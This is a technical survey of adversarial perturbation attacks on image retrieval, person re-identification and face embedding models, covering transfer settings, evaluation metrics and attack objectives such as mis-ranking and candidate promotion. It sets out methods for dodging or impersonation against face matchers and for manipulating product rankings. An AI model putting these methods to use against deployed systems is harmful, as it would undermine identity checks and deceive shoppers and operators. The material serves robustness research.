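# Adversarial Transfer to Image Retrieval, Person Re-identification and Face Embedding Models

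## How image search and identity matching work, and what an adversarial perturbation does to them

Image search engines, person re-identification systems and face matchers compare images by using a neural network to convert each one into a vector, called an embedding, that is typically a few hundred numbers long. Training pushes the embeddings of two photographs of the same shoe, or the same face, close together. To run a search, the system computes the embedding of the search image (the query), measures its distance to the embedding of every image in a stored collection (the gallery), and sorts the gallery by that distance.

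An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, usually too faint for a person to notice, computed to make a network's output wrong. Most research on these perturbations concerns classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. Search and matching need separate treatment because they output a ranking or a distance, and there may be no label to get wrong.

### From an image to a ranked list

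Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, write the network as a function f and the distance between a query q and a gallery image c as

d(q, c) = ‖f(q) − f(c)‖,

the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two vectors. If one gallery image resembles the query more than another does, a good network gives it the smaller distance. Many systems use cosine similarity instead, the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The choice often makes no difference to the order. Most networks scale every embedding to length one, and for such vectors the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so both measures sort a gallery identically. Some papers report squared distances, which run from 0 to 4 on this scale rather than from 0 to 2.

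In image or product retrieval, the query is a picture of an item, and the correct results are other pictures of that item or of its class. Stanford Online Products, a common benchmark, contains about 120,000 eBay photographs in roughly 23,000 classes.

Person re-identification applies the same procedure to pedestrians. *Deep Learning for Person Re-identification* (Ye, Shen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as finding a person of interest across cameras whose views do not overlap. The network has to handle changes in viewpoint, lighting, pose and resolution, as well as people partly hidden behind others. The benchmark that recurs most often is Market-1501, introduced in *Person Re-Identification Meets Image Search* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2015). It covers 1,501 people in 32,643 cropped images from six cameras outside a campus supermarket.

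Face matching comes in two forms. Verification compares one face with one claimed identity, as at a passport gate: the system accepts the claim if the distance falls below a fixed threshold. Identification compares one face with a whole database. The best-known early embedding system for faces, described by Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, handles both with the same 128-number embedding, by thresholding a distance for verification and looking up nearest neighbours for identification. (Writing on biometrics often says "template" for embedding, as the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) does.)

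Identification often uses a threshold too, which affects what an attacker has to achieve. When police use a system to generate leads, a human reviews the candidate list and the threshold is effectively zero. When nobody reviews the results, the operator sets a threshold strict enough that most searches for people who are not in the database return nothing. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, measured how many correct matches such a threshold loses for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). With good portraits and a gallery of 12 million people, the best algorithms failed to put the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches. With a threshold that let just one in a thousand searches for absent people return a false match, the best algorithms missed 3 to 5% of the people who were present. Many of those misses were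 correct first results whose score fell below the threshold.

Large galleries require such strictness because each comparison could produce a false match. When the chance per comparison is small, the false positive rate of a search is roughly the sum of those chances over everyone enrolled (NIST, 2022). In a gallery of 12 million, one false alarm per 400 searches corresponds to about one false match in five billion comparisons.

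### Training a network to get distances right

Metric learning is the name for training a network on the distances between its embeddings. Its standard tool is the triplet loss, a penalty computed on three images at a time:

L = [β + d(q, p) − d(q, n)]₊

Here q is a query image (also called the anchor), p is a "positive", another image of the same item or person, n is a "negative", an image of a different one, and the constant β is the margin. The brackets with the plus sign mean that a value below zero counts as zero. The loss is therefore zero when the negative is farther from the query than the positive is by at least β. With β = 0.2, a positive at distance 0.4 from the query and a negative at 0.7, the sum is −0.1 and the loss is zero. If the negative is at 0.5 instead, the loss is 0.1, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. Schroff and colleagues used this loss with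 squared distances and a margin of 0.2.

Most triplets are easy, so training depends on finding hard ones, but using triplets that are too hard early on does harm. Schroff and colleagues found that always choosing the nearest negative could produce a collapsed model, in which every image gets the same embedding, so all distances are zero and the loss stays at β. Adversarial training, which feeds a network deliberately difficult images, carries the same risk.

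Many re-identification networks are instead trained as ordinary classifiers, with one class per person in the training set. Engineers then discard the final classifying layer and use the activations beneath it as the embedding. Bai, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification*, trained three of their four baseline networks this way and the fourth with the triplet loss. With either method, the finished system compares images by the distance between their embeddings and does not use the training classes.

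### Why there is no class to flip

That also lets these systems handle things they have never seen. Market-1501 splits its people into roughly equal halves for training and testing, with no overlap. Schroff and colleagues tested face matching on about a million images of people absent from the training data. In both cases the label set is open, meaning that the items or people at test time were not classes in training. Ye and colleagues call the usual research setting "closed-world", partly because the query person always appears in the gallery, but the people can still be new to the network.

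An attack on a classifier aims to push an image over the boundary between its correct class and another. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Adversarial Examples*, give two reasons why this goal suits image search badly. First, the pedestrians in the Market-1501 test set belong to none of the roughly 750 classes the network learned, so the attacker has no correct class to push the image out of, only the class of whichever training person scores highest. Second, search compares embeddings, which an attack on the class scores changes only indirectly.

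Bai and colleagues point out that an image near a class boundary can cross it with a tiny step that barely changes its distances to other images. An image can also move far within one class and lose all its former neighbours. Search depends on these distances, and they attacked them directly by altering gallery images. In a single illustrative case, on a network whose weights they had, the similarity between a query and a true match fell from 0.829 to 0.105, while the similarity to a different person rose from 0.120 to 0.803.

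Another difference is that a classifier labels each image independently, whereas a gallery image's rank depends on the query and on every other image in the gallery, as Zhou and colleagues stress. The same displacement can lower an image's rank by hundreds of places in a crowded gallery and leave it unchanged in a sparse one.

### Computing a perturbation

Let x be an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, and let r be the change added to it. Usually, no pixel value may change by more than ε, the perturbation budget, and x + r must still be a valid image. Papers state ε either as a fraction of the pixel range or as a number of brightness steps, of which an ordinary 8-bit image has 255. A budget of 8 steps, written 8/255, is about 0.03 of the range. Zheng and colleagues tested budgets from 2 to 16 steps and regarded larger ones as perceptible.

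The perturbation budget limits how far each value can move but not how many values can move. A colour image of 256 by 128 pixels, a size used for pedestrian images, has 98,304 values, and an attack can shift all of them slightly, each in whichever direction does the most damage.

To find those directions, most attackers use projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference method, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. The attacker chooses a quantity J to increase. Against a classifier J is the error on the correct label; against an embedding network it is some function of distances, for instance the distance between the query and a correct gallery image. The attacker then repeats

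xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ)) ).

Each round has two steps:

- The gradient ∇J gives, for every pixel value, whether a slight increase would raise or lower J. The attacker moves each value by a small fixed amount α in the direction that raises J.
- Clipping (the "projection") pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original image or left the valid range.

For a budget of 0.01, *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (Zhou, Niu and colleagues, 2020) uses ten steps of 1/255 each. Without clipping, these steps could change a pixel value by up to 10/255, about four times the budget. To lower J, for example to bring an image closer to a query, the attacker subtracts each step instead of adding it.

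Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from many random points within the budget and found that it kept reaching similar values of J. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based methods would not do much better. They tested only classifiers of digits and small photographs, so the finding may not hold for rankings.

### Surrogate, attacked model and transfer

Computing a gradient through a network requires its weights. An attack is white-box if the attacker has the weights and black-box otherwise. Black-box attackers commonly compute the perturbation on a different network, the surrogate model, and then feed the perturbed image to the attacked model. Transfer is any effect the perturbation has on the attacked model. Bai and colleagues count an attack as black-box if the two networks differ in structure, weights or both, which covers cases that vary widely in difficulty.

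The attacked model receives only the altered image and computes its own embedding from it. The coordinates of its embedding space have no fixed relation to the surrogate's and may differ in number. The attacker therefore cannot move the image to a chosen point in that space, and has to rely on both networks responding to the same faint patterns. This reliance weakens attacks in classification, where Mądry and colleagues' hardened network for small photographs kept 46% accuracy under the strongest white-box attack and 64% under transfer attacks.

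### Scoring the damage

Recall@1, which re-identification papers call rank-1 accuracy, is the share of queries whose first result is correct. It ignores all later results, a serious omission on Market-1501, where each query has on average 14.8 correct images in the gallery, so the benchmark's makers adopted mean average precision (mAP). For each correct image in a query's ranked list, precision is the share of results down to and including that image that are correct. Average precision is the mean of these shares over all the query's correct images, and mAP is the mean of average precision over all queries. Zheng and colleagues give three example lists that all begin with a correct result. Recall@1 is perfect for each of them, while average precision is 1, 1 and 0.41.

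Zhou and colleagues measure attacks on a single gallery image (a candidate) by its normalized rank, which is its position in the ranking divided by the size of the gallery, so values near 0% are at the top. A randomly chosen candidate starts at about 50%, and an attack that promotes it should push the figure towards 0%. Attacks that demote a candidate normally start with one already near the top. In the 2020 experiments on Stanford Online Products, a white-box perturbation with ε = 0.01 moved candidates from an average normalized rank of 50% to 0.0% for a single chosen query.

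In a hypothetical example, three gallery images are at distances 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1 from a query, and only the nearest is correct, so recall@1 and average precision are both 1. An attacker then perturbs the correct image so that its distance grows to 0.9, which moves it to second place, behind the image at 0.7.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the correct image | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Its place in the list | 1st | 2nd |
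| Recall@1 for this query | 1 | 0 |
| Average precision | 1 | 1/2 |
| Its normalized rank | 33% | 67% |

If the attack had moved the image only to 0.65, every score would have stayed the same, even though the image's embedding would have shifted considerably. The scores would also have stayed the same after the move to 0.9 if the nearest wrong image had been at 0.95 instead of 0.7.

In a candidate attack, the attacker changes the correct image and must move its embedding by more than 0.3, the gap to its nearest rival, to overturn the original order. In a query attack, the attacker changes the query, which alters all three distances at once. A shift of little more than 0.15 in the right direction can be enough, because one distance can grow while another shrinks. The choice of attack depends on what the attacker can access. A dishonest seller controls a product photograph in the gallery, while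 someone who intercepts a customer's upload controls the query.

Verification compares a distance with a threshold instead of ranking images. If the three images were faces and the threshold were 0.8, the move from 0.4 to 0.9 would turn an accepted match into a rejection, regardless of the other two images. With a threshold of 1.0, the match would still be accepted, even though the image had lost first place in the ranking. A face attacker who only wants to avoid recognition (dodging) may therefore only need to push the distance past the threshold, while one who wants to pass as a specific other person (impersonation) has to bring the embedding close to that person's.

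## What "unseen" can mean: models, training data and galleries

An attacked system can be unseen in several senses. Its network may have a different architecture (arrangement of layers) from the surrogate's, or its developers may have trained it on different images. The queries may come from cameras the attacker never sampled, and the attacker may not know what the gallery contains. Even if the network is identical, the system may resize images or process the embedding in ways the attacker did not expect. Some of these differences hardly weaken an attack, and others almost stop it.

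### Which differences matter

Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019), in *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, split an image search system into four steps. The system first resizes the image, then convolutional layers produce a grid of activations for each of several hundred channels. Pooling reduces each grid to one number, such as its maximum or average. Finally, some systems apply whitening, a transformation learned from other images that recentres the vector of pooled numbers and evens out the variation among its components.

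They assumed an attacker who knows the convolutional layers but may not know the other steps. The attacker alters an innocuous picture, such as a flower, until it returns the same results as a hidden query. The attack succeeds if mAP stays close to the hidden query's. On photographs of Paris landmarks, using the older network AlexNet, they optimized images for one pooling method and tested them with four others, which lowered mAP by at most 4.4 points. Whitening lowered mAP by 0.2 points at full resolution and by 5.1 when the system also shrank images to 768 pixels.

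Resizing did more harm on another network, ResNet18, where shrinking the images to 512 pixels lowered mAP by 20.7 points from 49.7. The drop shrank to 11.9 points when the attacker blurred the image during optimization, so that the perturbation relied less on fine detail. The attack failed against VGG16, whose convolutional layers the attacker had not used, and mAP fell by 47.4 points from 54.0.

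Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval*, found a similar result for an attack with the opposite aim, which was to ruin the search results. They computed a single perturbation to add to every query. A perturbation computed on a VGG-16 system lowered the retrieval scores of a VGG-16 system with different pooling by 66%, but lowered those of AlexNet and ResNet101 systems by only 16 to 20%.

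Transfer also depends on how the surrogate was trained. Li and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and changed the surrogate's weights. Patterns computed on networks with random weights lowered scores by 5.5% for AlexNet and 1.7% for VGG-16. When the surrogates were trained only to classify ImageNet, a large general photograph collection, the reductions were 33.0% and 28.9%. The attacked systems had all been trained on ImageNet before being adapted to landmarks. Two systems adapted to different collections may still share a starting point that an attacker can exploit.

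Two papers that both attack "ResNet-50" may be attacking networks with different weights, one harder to attack than the other. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* that the widely used torchvision library now supplies ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation, which resist attacks better than the old ones.

The gallery may also be unknown, and the effect of any displacement depends on it. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2019) assumed in *Beyond Universal Person Re-ID Attack* that the attacker cannot obtain the gallery. They computed their perturbation from 800 training images, treating each image in a batch as a query and the rest of the batch as its gallery.

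### What papers call black-box

Researchers use "black-box" for most of these situations. Bai and colleagues required only that the attacked model differ from the attacker's in structure or weights. *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking* (2020), whose attack later papers call Mis-Ranking, defines a black-box attacker as one with no access to the training data or the attacked model, but its cross-dataset experiments use the same architecture for both models. *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* (2025) applies the term to any attacker with limited or no access to the model's internals, which would include one who can submit images and study the outputs.

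"Cross-dataset" is just as loose a term. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) uses it for transfer between models trained on different datasets. Ding and colleagues use it both for pairs of models with the same architecture and for pairs with different architectures, and the results differ widely between the two. In one version of their attack, they computed the perturbation on a ResNet50 trained on MSMT17, a large pedestrian dataset. It removed 83.7% of the mAP of a ResNet50 trained on Market-1501, but only 21.4% of the mAP of a SENet154 trained on the same images.

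### Six settings for re-identification

*Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification* (Bian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lays out the combinations more systematically. Its attack trains a generator network to produce a perturbation for each query. In every setting, the surrogates are three networks trained on DukeMTMC, another pedestrian dataset, and the generator learns from images in DukeMTMC, CUHK03 and MSMT17.

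| Setting | Architecture of the attacked models | Their training data | Source of the queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-dataset | Same three as the surrogates | Market-1501 | Market-1501 |
| Cross-dataset and test | Same three as the surrogates | Market-1501 | VIPeR |
| Cross-model | Eight others | DukeMTMC | DukeMTMC |
| Cross-model and test | Eight others | Market-1501 | DukeMTMC |
| Cross-model and dataset | Eight others | Market-1501 | Market-1501 |
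| Cross-model, dataset and test | Eight others | Market-1501 | VIPeR |

"Test" in these names means that the queries come from a different dataset than the one the attacked model was trained on, regardless of the surrogate. Bian and colleagues consider this the most realistic condition, because a deployed system rarely receives images that resemble its training set.

The cross-model setting changes only the architecture. The cross-dataset setting keeps the architecture but uses training data and queries that are new to the attacker, and the queries still match the attacked model. The cross-dataset and test setting keeps only the architecture fixed. In the cross-model and test setting, only the source of the queries is the same as in the attacker's training. The cross-model and dataset setting changes the architecture, training data and queries, but the queries still match the attacked model.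 In the last setting, they no longer do.

Only one of the six settings therefore isolates a single cause. If an attack does worse in cross-dataset than on its own surrogates, either the new weights or the new pedestrians could be responsible. At least two of the eight "other" architectures also resemble surrogates. BOT is built on a ResNet, as is one surrogate, and TransReID is a vision transformer, like another. The protocol does not vary resizing or other processing steps.

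### The mean mAP drop rate

To summarize an attack on several models, Bian and colleagues average the models' mAP on clean queries (A) and on altered queries (A′). The mean mAP drop rate is the share of the clean average that the attack removes:

mDR = (A − A′) / A.

In the cross-model and dataset setting, their attack lowered average mAP from 76.7 to 23.3:

(76.7 − 23.3) / 76.7 = 53.4 / 76.7 = 69.6%.

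With VIPeR queries, in the cross-model, dataset and test setting, it fell from 38.0 to 18.5:

(38.0 − 18.5) / 38.0 = 19.5 / 38.0 = 51.3%.

Absolute mAP scores from different settings should not be compared, because the clean scores differ. The attack on VIPeR queries left 18.5 points instead of 23.3, but it removed a smaller share of the clean score. The eight networks had been trained on Market-1501, and their clean mAP on VIPeR was only about half as high. The cross-model and test setting left just 8.7 points, from a clean score of 21.6, but its mDR of 59.7% is still below the 69.6% of the setting that left 23.3.

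Dividing by the clean score corrects for differences in that score, but not for the score a random ranking would get, which depends on gallery size. Suppose each query has one correct image in a gallery of N, and an attack makes the ranking completely random. The expected average precision is then (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) / N, which is about 5.2% for 100 images and 0.1% for 10,000. If the clean mAP is 38%, this attack gives an mDR of 86% in the small gallery and over 99% in the large one.

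The name is also used for more than one calculation. Ding and colleagues apply the formula to one model at a time. Li and colleagues average fourteen separate drop rates, from several test sets and two measures of ranking quality. Averaging the eight models' separate drop rates in Bian and colleagues' last setting gives 53.9% instead of 51.3%. The two averages are close, but the individual drop rates range from 36% for the most resistant model to 69% for the least.

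### Where the other measures mislead

Rank-1 accuracy after an attack means little without the clean accuracy. In the Mis-Ranking paper's cross-dataset tests, the attack cut rank-1 accuracy from 91.8% to 34.3% on Market-1501, a relative drop of 63%, and from 61.5% to 4.9% on CUHK03, a relative drop of 92%. The paper also reports 35.1% after the attack on MSMT17, but its table of clean scores does not include that dataset.

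The same attack can also affect rank-1 accuracy and mAP differently. One of Ding and colleagues' perturbations, computed on the small network ShuffleNet, removed 12.9% of SENet154's mAP on Market-1501 but only 6.6% of its rank-1 accuracy. The top result often stayed correct while correct images further down the list fell in the ranking.

Normalized rank has a different weakness, because a large change in it may be invisible to users. In Zhou and colleagues' white-box tests on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the strongest attack raised randomly chosen candidates from 50% to 1.3%. The gallery held 10,000 images, so 1.3% is about 130th place, far below anything a shopper would look at. Demotion started from an average rank of 1.9%, or about 190th place, so users may not notice a drop to 15.5% either.

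Face papers commonly report a success rate, the share of attempts that end on the attacker's side of a threshold. The rate depends on the threshold, and it counts pairs the system rejected before the attack as successful dodging unless researchers exclude them. Classifier research has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues' formula counts every altered image that the attacked model misclassifies, including those it would have misclassified anyway. In their benchmark, most gradient-based attacks, including some that did poorly elsewhere, scored between 39% and 44% against one adversarially trained network. This suggests that much of the score comes from the network's ordinary errors.

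### Gallery size, noise and budgets

Suppose that after an attack, each wrong image in the gallery has an independent one in a thousand chance of being closer to the query than the correct image is. In a gallery of 100 wrong images, the correct one stays first with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. With 10,000 wrong images, the probability is below 0.01%. The same attack can therefore look stronger in a paper that uses a larger gallery. Normalized rank hardly changes between the two cases, but it doesn't show how much less often the correct image ranks first, which users would notice.

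Random noise can also account for part of an attack's measured effect. The Mis-Ranking paper includes a control with a budget of 40/255, in which uniform random noise at random locations cut rank-1 accuracy from 91.8% to 51.1%. The learned perturbation in the same comparison cut it to 39.7%, so noise alone caused nearly four-fifths of the drop. That budget is unusually large, and noise presumably does much less at 8/255. But transfer effects can be small too, and without a control at the same budget we can't tell how much of a 10% drop comes from the attack's design.

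Perturbation budgets vary between papers. Bian and colleagues used 8/255, Ding and colleagues 10/255, and the Mis-Ranking paper 16/255, which Wang and colleagues describe as common practice for classifiers. *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense* includes tests at both 8/255 and 10/255. These differences can change results substantially. In white-box tests, Mis-Ranking reduced rank-1 accuracy to 24.4% at 10/255 and to 1.4% at 16/255. Bian and colleagues retrained older attacks at 8/255 for their comparison, so their figures for those attacks are not comparable with the original ones.

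Attacks with the same budget can also differ in how visibly they change an image. At a budget of 8/255, Bian and colleagues measured the structural similarity between altered images and the originals, where 1 means identical, and four attacks scored between 0.838 and 0.951. Wang and colleagues advise saving altered images as ordinary files before testing them, because some researchers feed the network fractional pixel values that an image file cannot store. A small budget of 0.01, for example, is 2.55 brightness steps, of which a saved 8-bit image can use only two.

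Comparisons between attacks also need to match the attackers' resources. In the cross-model and dataset setting, Bian and colleagues' attack beat the best rival trained on a single surrogate by 20 points of mDR, but the lead shrank to 7.6 points when they gave the rivals the same three surrogates and three datasets. *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion* (2025) reports 72.4% in this setting, against 69.6% for Bian and colleagues. The two figures are unusually comparable because the eight attacked models, clean scores and budget are the same, although the newer attack used one surrogate and a model trained on both images and text, while Bian and colleagues used three surrogates.

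## Attack objectives that displace an embedding and objectives that reorder a ranking

The attacker chooses which quantity projected gradient descent raises or lowers, and that choice determines what a successful attack does to the search results. The loosest objective only moves an image's embedding away from its clean position. The strictest requires several chosen images to appear in a specified order. Stricter objectives usually require more information about the gallery. They also leave fewer acceptable positions for the embedding, which may matter when the attacked model is not the surrogate.

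### Displacement

The least demanding objective needs only a surrogate model and the image x itself. The attacker looks for the perturbation r, within the budget, that solves

maximize d(x + r, x).

Zhou and colleagues call this an embedding shift. In Tolias and colleagues' cosine-similarity version, the attacker minimizes f(x + r)·f(x) + λ‖r‖². The second term replaces the fixed budget with a penalty on the size of the change, weighted by λ. *Query Attack via Opposite-Direction Feature* (2018) pushes the embedding towards the opposite of its clean direction. For embeddings of length one, all three objectives have the same ideal endpoint, −f(x), which is at the maximum distance of 2 from f(x).

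If a query's embedding reached −f(x), its cosine similarity to every gallery image would change sign, and the search would return the gallery in reverse order. A partial move can change the order much less. If an attack turns the query's embedding by 60 degrees in a direction perpendicular to every gallery embedding, all the cosines halve and the order of the results stays the same, even though the embedding has moved by a distance of 1. A large gallery leaves no perfectly perpendicular direction, but the example shows that a large displacement of a query does not guarantee a large change in its results.

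If the attacker instead displaces a gallery image in the same way, its similarity to a matching query halves while the other gallery images' similarities stay the same, so it falls in the ranking. The same displacement could also move a face's similarity score across a matcher's threshold.

When an attack successfully displaces the query, the search looks broken to the user because it returns irrelevant results, which the attacker did not choose. A displaced gallery image stops appearing in results where it should.

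### Matching a chosen image

In Tolias and colleagues' targeted mismatch attack, which disguises a hidden query as an innocuous picture, the attacker picks the destination. With t for the hidden image (the target) and x_c for the innocuous one (the carrier), the attacker looks for an image x that solves

minimize 1 − f(x)·f(t) + λ‖x − x_c‖².

The first term is zero when x and t have the same embedding, and the second keeps x looking like the carrier. The attacker needs the target image and a surrogate model but no labels or gallery, because a query with the target's embedding retrieves the same results as the target from any gallery. Tolias and colleagues intended the attack for a benign use, letting people check whether a search engine has indexed a private or copyrighted picture without uploading that picture.

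This loss assumes that the attacker knows how the system pools its activations. For attackers who don't, Tolias and colleagues tried matching the whole grid of activations before pooling. Identical grids guarantee identical embeddings under any pooling method, but the target's content sometimes became visible in the altered image, which the attack is meant to avoid. A looser alternative matches only a histogram of activation strengths in each channel, ignoring where in the image they occur. It still covers every pooling method that ignores position, runs faster, and avoids the visible traces. The attack failed when the convolutional layers changed, and neither variant addresses that problem.

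### Pushing and pulling with other images

Bai and colleagues attack the distance d between an image x and a second image p by adding a perturbation r to x. If both images show the same person, the attacker maximizes d(p, x + r), and the perturbed image ranks lower in searches for that person. If they show different people, the attacker minimizes the distance, and the perturbed image ranks near the top of searches that use p. When the attacker has several surrogate networks, Bai and colleagues average the distances that the networks compute. Averaging the networks' outputs may be impossible because the outputs can differ in dimension.

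Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2020), in *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks*, call the second image a guide, which can either push the attacked image away or pull it closer. A pull towards another person may, on its own, leave the image fairly close to its own identity. A push alone may send it into a region with no other images, so it has to move farther before its ranking changes.

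The Self-Metric Attack of Bouniot and colleagues displaces an image's embedding without needing a second photograph. The attacker copies the image, changes the copy slightly at random, and then pushes the copy's embedding away from the original's. The random change is needed because an unaltered copy is at distance zero from the original, where the gradient of the squared distance is zero and gives no direction to move in. In their white-box tests, this attack did about as well as attacks that push away from a real second photograph.

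Their Furthest-Negative Attack uses every image available. As *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* writes it, the attacker solves

maximize Σ d(x + r, p) − Σ d(x + r, n),

where the first sum runs over other images p of the same person, and the second over images n of whichever person is farthest away. The attacker therefore needs photographs with identity labels, or at least a way to group them. If the attack succeeds on a query, the top results show one particular stranger and the correct images drop towards the bottom. Bouniot and colleagues found that pulling towards the farthest person worked better than pulling towards a random one. Pushing contributed more at small budgets and pulling more at large ones, and using both always did best.

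The extra information helps an attack more when the network's embeddings are harder to move. *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense* reports white-box attacks on a ResNet50 with Market-1501 images and a budget of 8/255. The undefended network's mAP fell from 78.5 to 0.3 under the Self-Metric Attack and to 0.2 under the Furthest-Negative Attack, so guides made no practical difference. For the network trained with the paper's own defence, mAP fell from 68.5 to 50.1 under the Self-Metric Attack and to 32.0 under the Furthest-Negative Attack. One explanation is that almost any direction works if an attack can move the embedding very far, so the choice of direction matters more when movement is limited.

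### Mis-ranking

*Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking* turns the triplet loss around. For an altered image x̃, the attacker minimizes

L = [ max d²(x̃, n) − min d²(x̃, p) + Δ ]₊,

where n runs over images of other people in a batch, p over images of the same person, and Δ is a margin. The loss selects the farthest stranger and pulls x̃ towards it, and selects the nearest correct match and pushes x̃ away from it.

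Suppose two correct matches are at squared distances of 0.2 and 0.3, two strangers are at 1.0 and 1.4, and the margin is 0.1. The loss is 1.4 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3. It reaches zero only when the farthest stranger is closer than the nearest correct match by at least the margin. Every stranger in the batch then ranks ahead of every correct match, which is a much stronger condition than one stranger ranking first.

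The attack trains a generator network with this loss, so the attacker needs labelled identities during training but only the image to be altered afterwards. The paper argues that the loss suits open label sets and may help the generator learn more transferable patterns. The full objective also includes a misclassification loss, a visual-quality loss and an adversarial loss from a second network trained to distinguish altered images from clean ones. The attack's transfer results therefore can't be attributed to the mis-ranking loss alone.

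In their robustness tests, Zhou and colleagues use a far less ambitious objective that pulls the query towards the nearest image of a different class. A small shift may be enough to ruin recall@1 while doing limited damage to mAP.

### Raising or lowering chosen images

A seller who wants one product to appear higher has a more specific goal. The natural quantity to minimize is the product's rank, but rank is a whole number that changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient. Zhou and colleagues replace it with a set of inequalities. Candidate c ranks first for query q if d(q, c) < d(q, x) for every other gallery image x. To raise c for a set of queries Q, they minimize

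L(CA+) = Σ Σ [ d(q, c) − d(q, x) ]₊,

summing over every query q in Q and every image x in the gallery X. Each term, called a hinge term, is the amount by which one inequality fails. To lower the candidate, they swap the two distances:

L(CA−) = Σ Σ [ d(q, x) − d(q, c) ]₊.

Suppose there is one query, with the candidate at distance 0.9 and three other images at 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1. The terms of the raising loss are

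[0.9 − 0.4]₊ + [0.9 − 0.7]₊ + [0.9 − 1.1]₊ = 0.5 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.7.

If a step brings the candidate to a distance of 0.8, it is still third, but the loss falls to 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the attacker can tell that the step helped. At 0.65 the candidate is second and the loss is 0.25. The loss reaches zero at 0.4, where the candidate ties with the top-ranked image. At the original distances, the loss for lowering the candidate's rank is only 0.2, because the candidate is already behind every image except the one at 1.1.

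When the candidate attack uses a single query q, altering the candidate c doesn't change the distances from q to the other gallery images. The gradient of the raising loss is therefore the gradient of d(q, c) multiplied by the number of images still ahead of c. Projected gradient descent uses only the sign of each component, so the multiplier has no effect. Until c reaches the top of the ranking, each step is the same as a step that pulls c towards q in Bai and colleagues' attack, and the attacker needs little knowledge of the gallery. With several queries, the multipliers give more weight to the queries for which c ranks badly.

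A query attack uses the same inequalities but alters q instead. To raise a set C of candidates, the attacker minimizes

L(QA+) = Σ Σ [ d(q + r, c) − d(q + r, x) ]₊,

summing over the candidates c in C and the gallery images x. The lowering version, L(QA−), again swaps the distances. Here every distance changes at once, so the direction of each step depends on which images are currently ahead, and the attacker needs the gallery or a good sample of it.

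If a candidate attack or a query attack succeeds, the shopper sees a product the attacker chose near the top of the results, or doesn't see a competitor's product that belongs there. A candidate attack leaves the other products in the same order, but a query attack can reorder the whole list, which the shopper may notice.

### Keeping the other results plausible

An altered picture of a lamp might promote the chosen product but also fill the page with shelves and toasters. To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues add a semantics-preserving term, which tries to keep the query's original top results near the top:

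L = L(QA±) + ξ · L(QA+ for the protected images).

In their 2020 experiments, the protected images are the top five results for the clean query, excluding the chosen candidates. The weight ξ sets how much the protected images' positions count in the attack objective. They measured how much this weight weakens white-box attacks on one candidate, using the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits and a perturbation budget of 0.3, or about 76 brightness steps. The table gives average normalized ranks after the attack.

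| Weight ξ | Candidate raised from 50% | Protected images | Candidate lowered from 0.5% | Protected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 33.6% | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 3.6% | 55.5% | 35.6% |
| 100 | 14.1% | 0.6% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 37.9% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.1% |

Without the term, the attack raises a random candidate almost to the top, but the original top five results fall to around rank 3,400 in a gallery of 10,000. With a weight of 10,000 on the term, those five stay within about the top ten, but the candidate barely moves. The default weight for raising candidates was 1, which puts the candidate at about rank 630, still far from the first page of results.

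Lowering a candidate's rank without disturbing the ranks of the protected images is especially hard. The candidate starts among the top 1% of results, so its embedding is probably close to those of the protected images, and moving the query away from the candidate tends to move it away from them too.

Adding more candidates also makes the attack harder, even with no protected images. At a weight of zero, the attack moved one random candidate from 50% to 0.2%, but moved ten only to an average of 29.6%. Ten random digits are scattered around the embedding space, so no query can be close to all of them.

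The 2021 attack replaces the constant weight with one that grows exponentially as the protected images fall in the ranking, up to a limit of a billion. On Fashion-MNIST, with a budget of about 0.3, the 2020 attack raised a single candidate to 6.3% while the protected images fell to 8.3% at worst. The 2021 attack kept the protected images within 0.7% but raised the candidate only to 40.3%. The networks were slightly different, but the stricter protection probably explains most of the gap. Weak results for query attacks may therefore reflect the attacker's concern for stealth as much as the network's resistance.

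### Whole lists and exact orders

The objectives so far build a ranking out of separate comparisons. *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* also tries a loss based on the entire list. It uses discounted cumulative gain, a standard score for search results in which each image has a relevance rating y and counts for less the lower it appears:

DCG = Σ (2^y − 1) / log₂(i + 1),

where i is the image's position. An image with a rating of 1 contributes 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.29 in tenth. Dividing by the score of the ideal ordering gives the normalized version, NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1.

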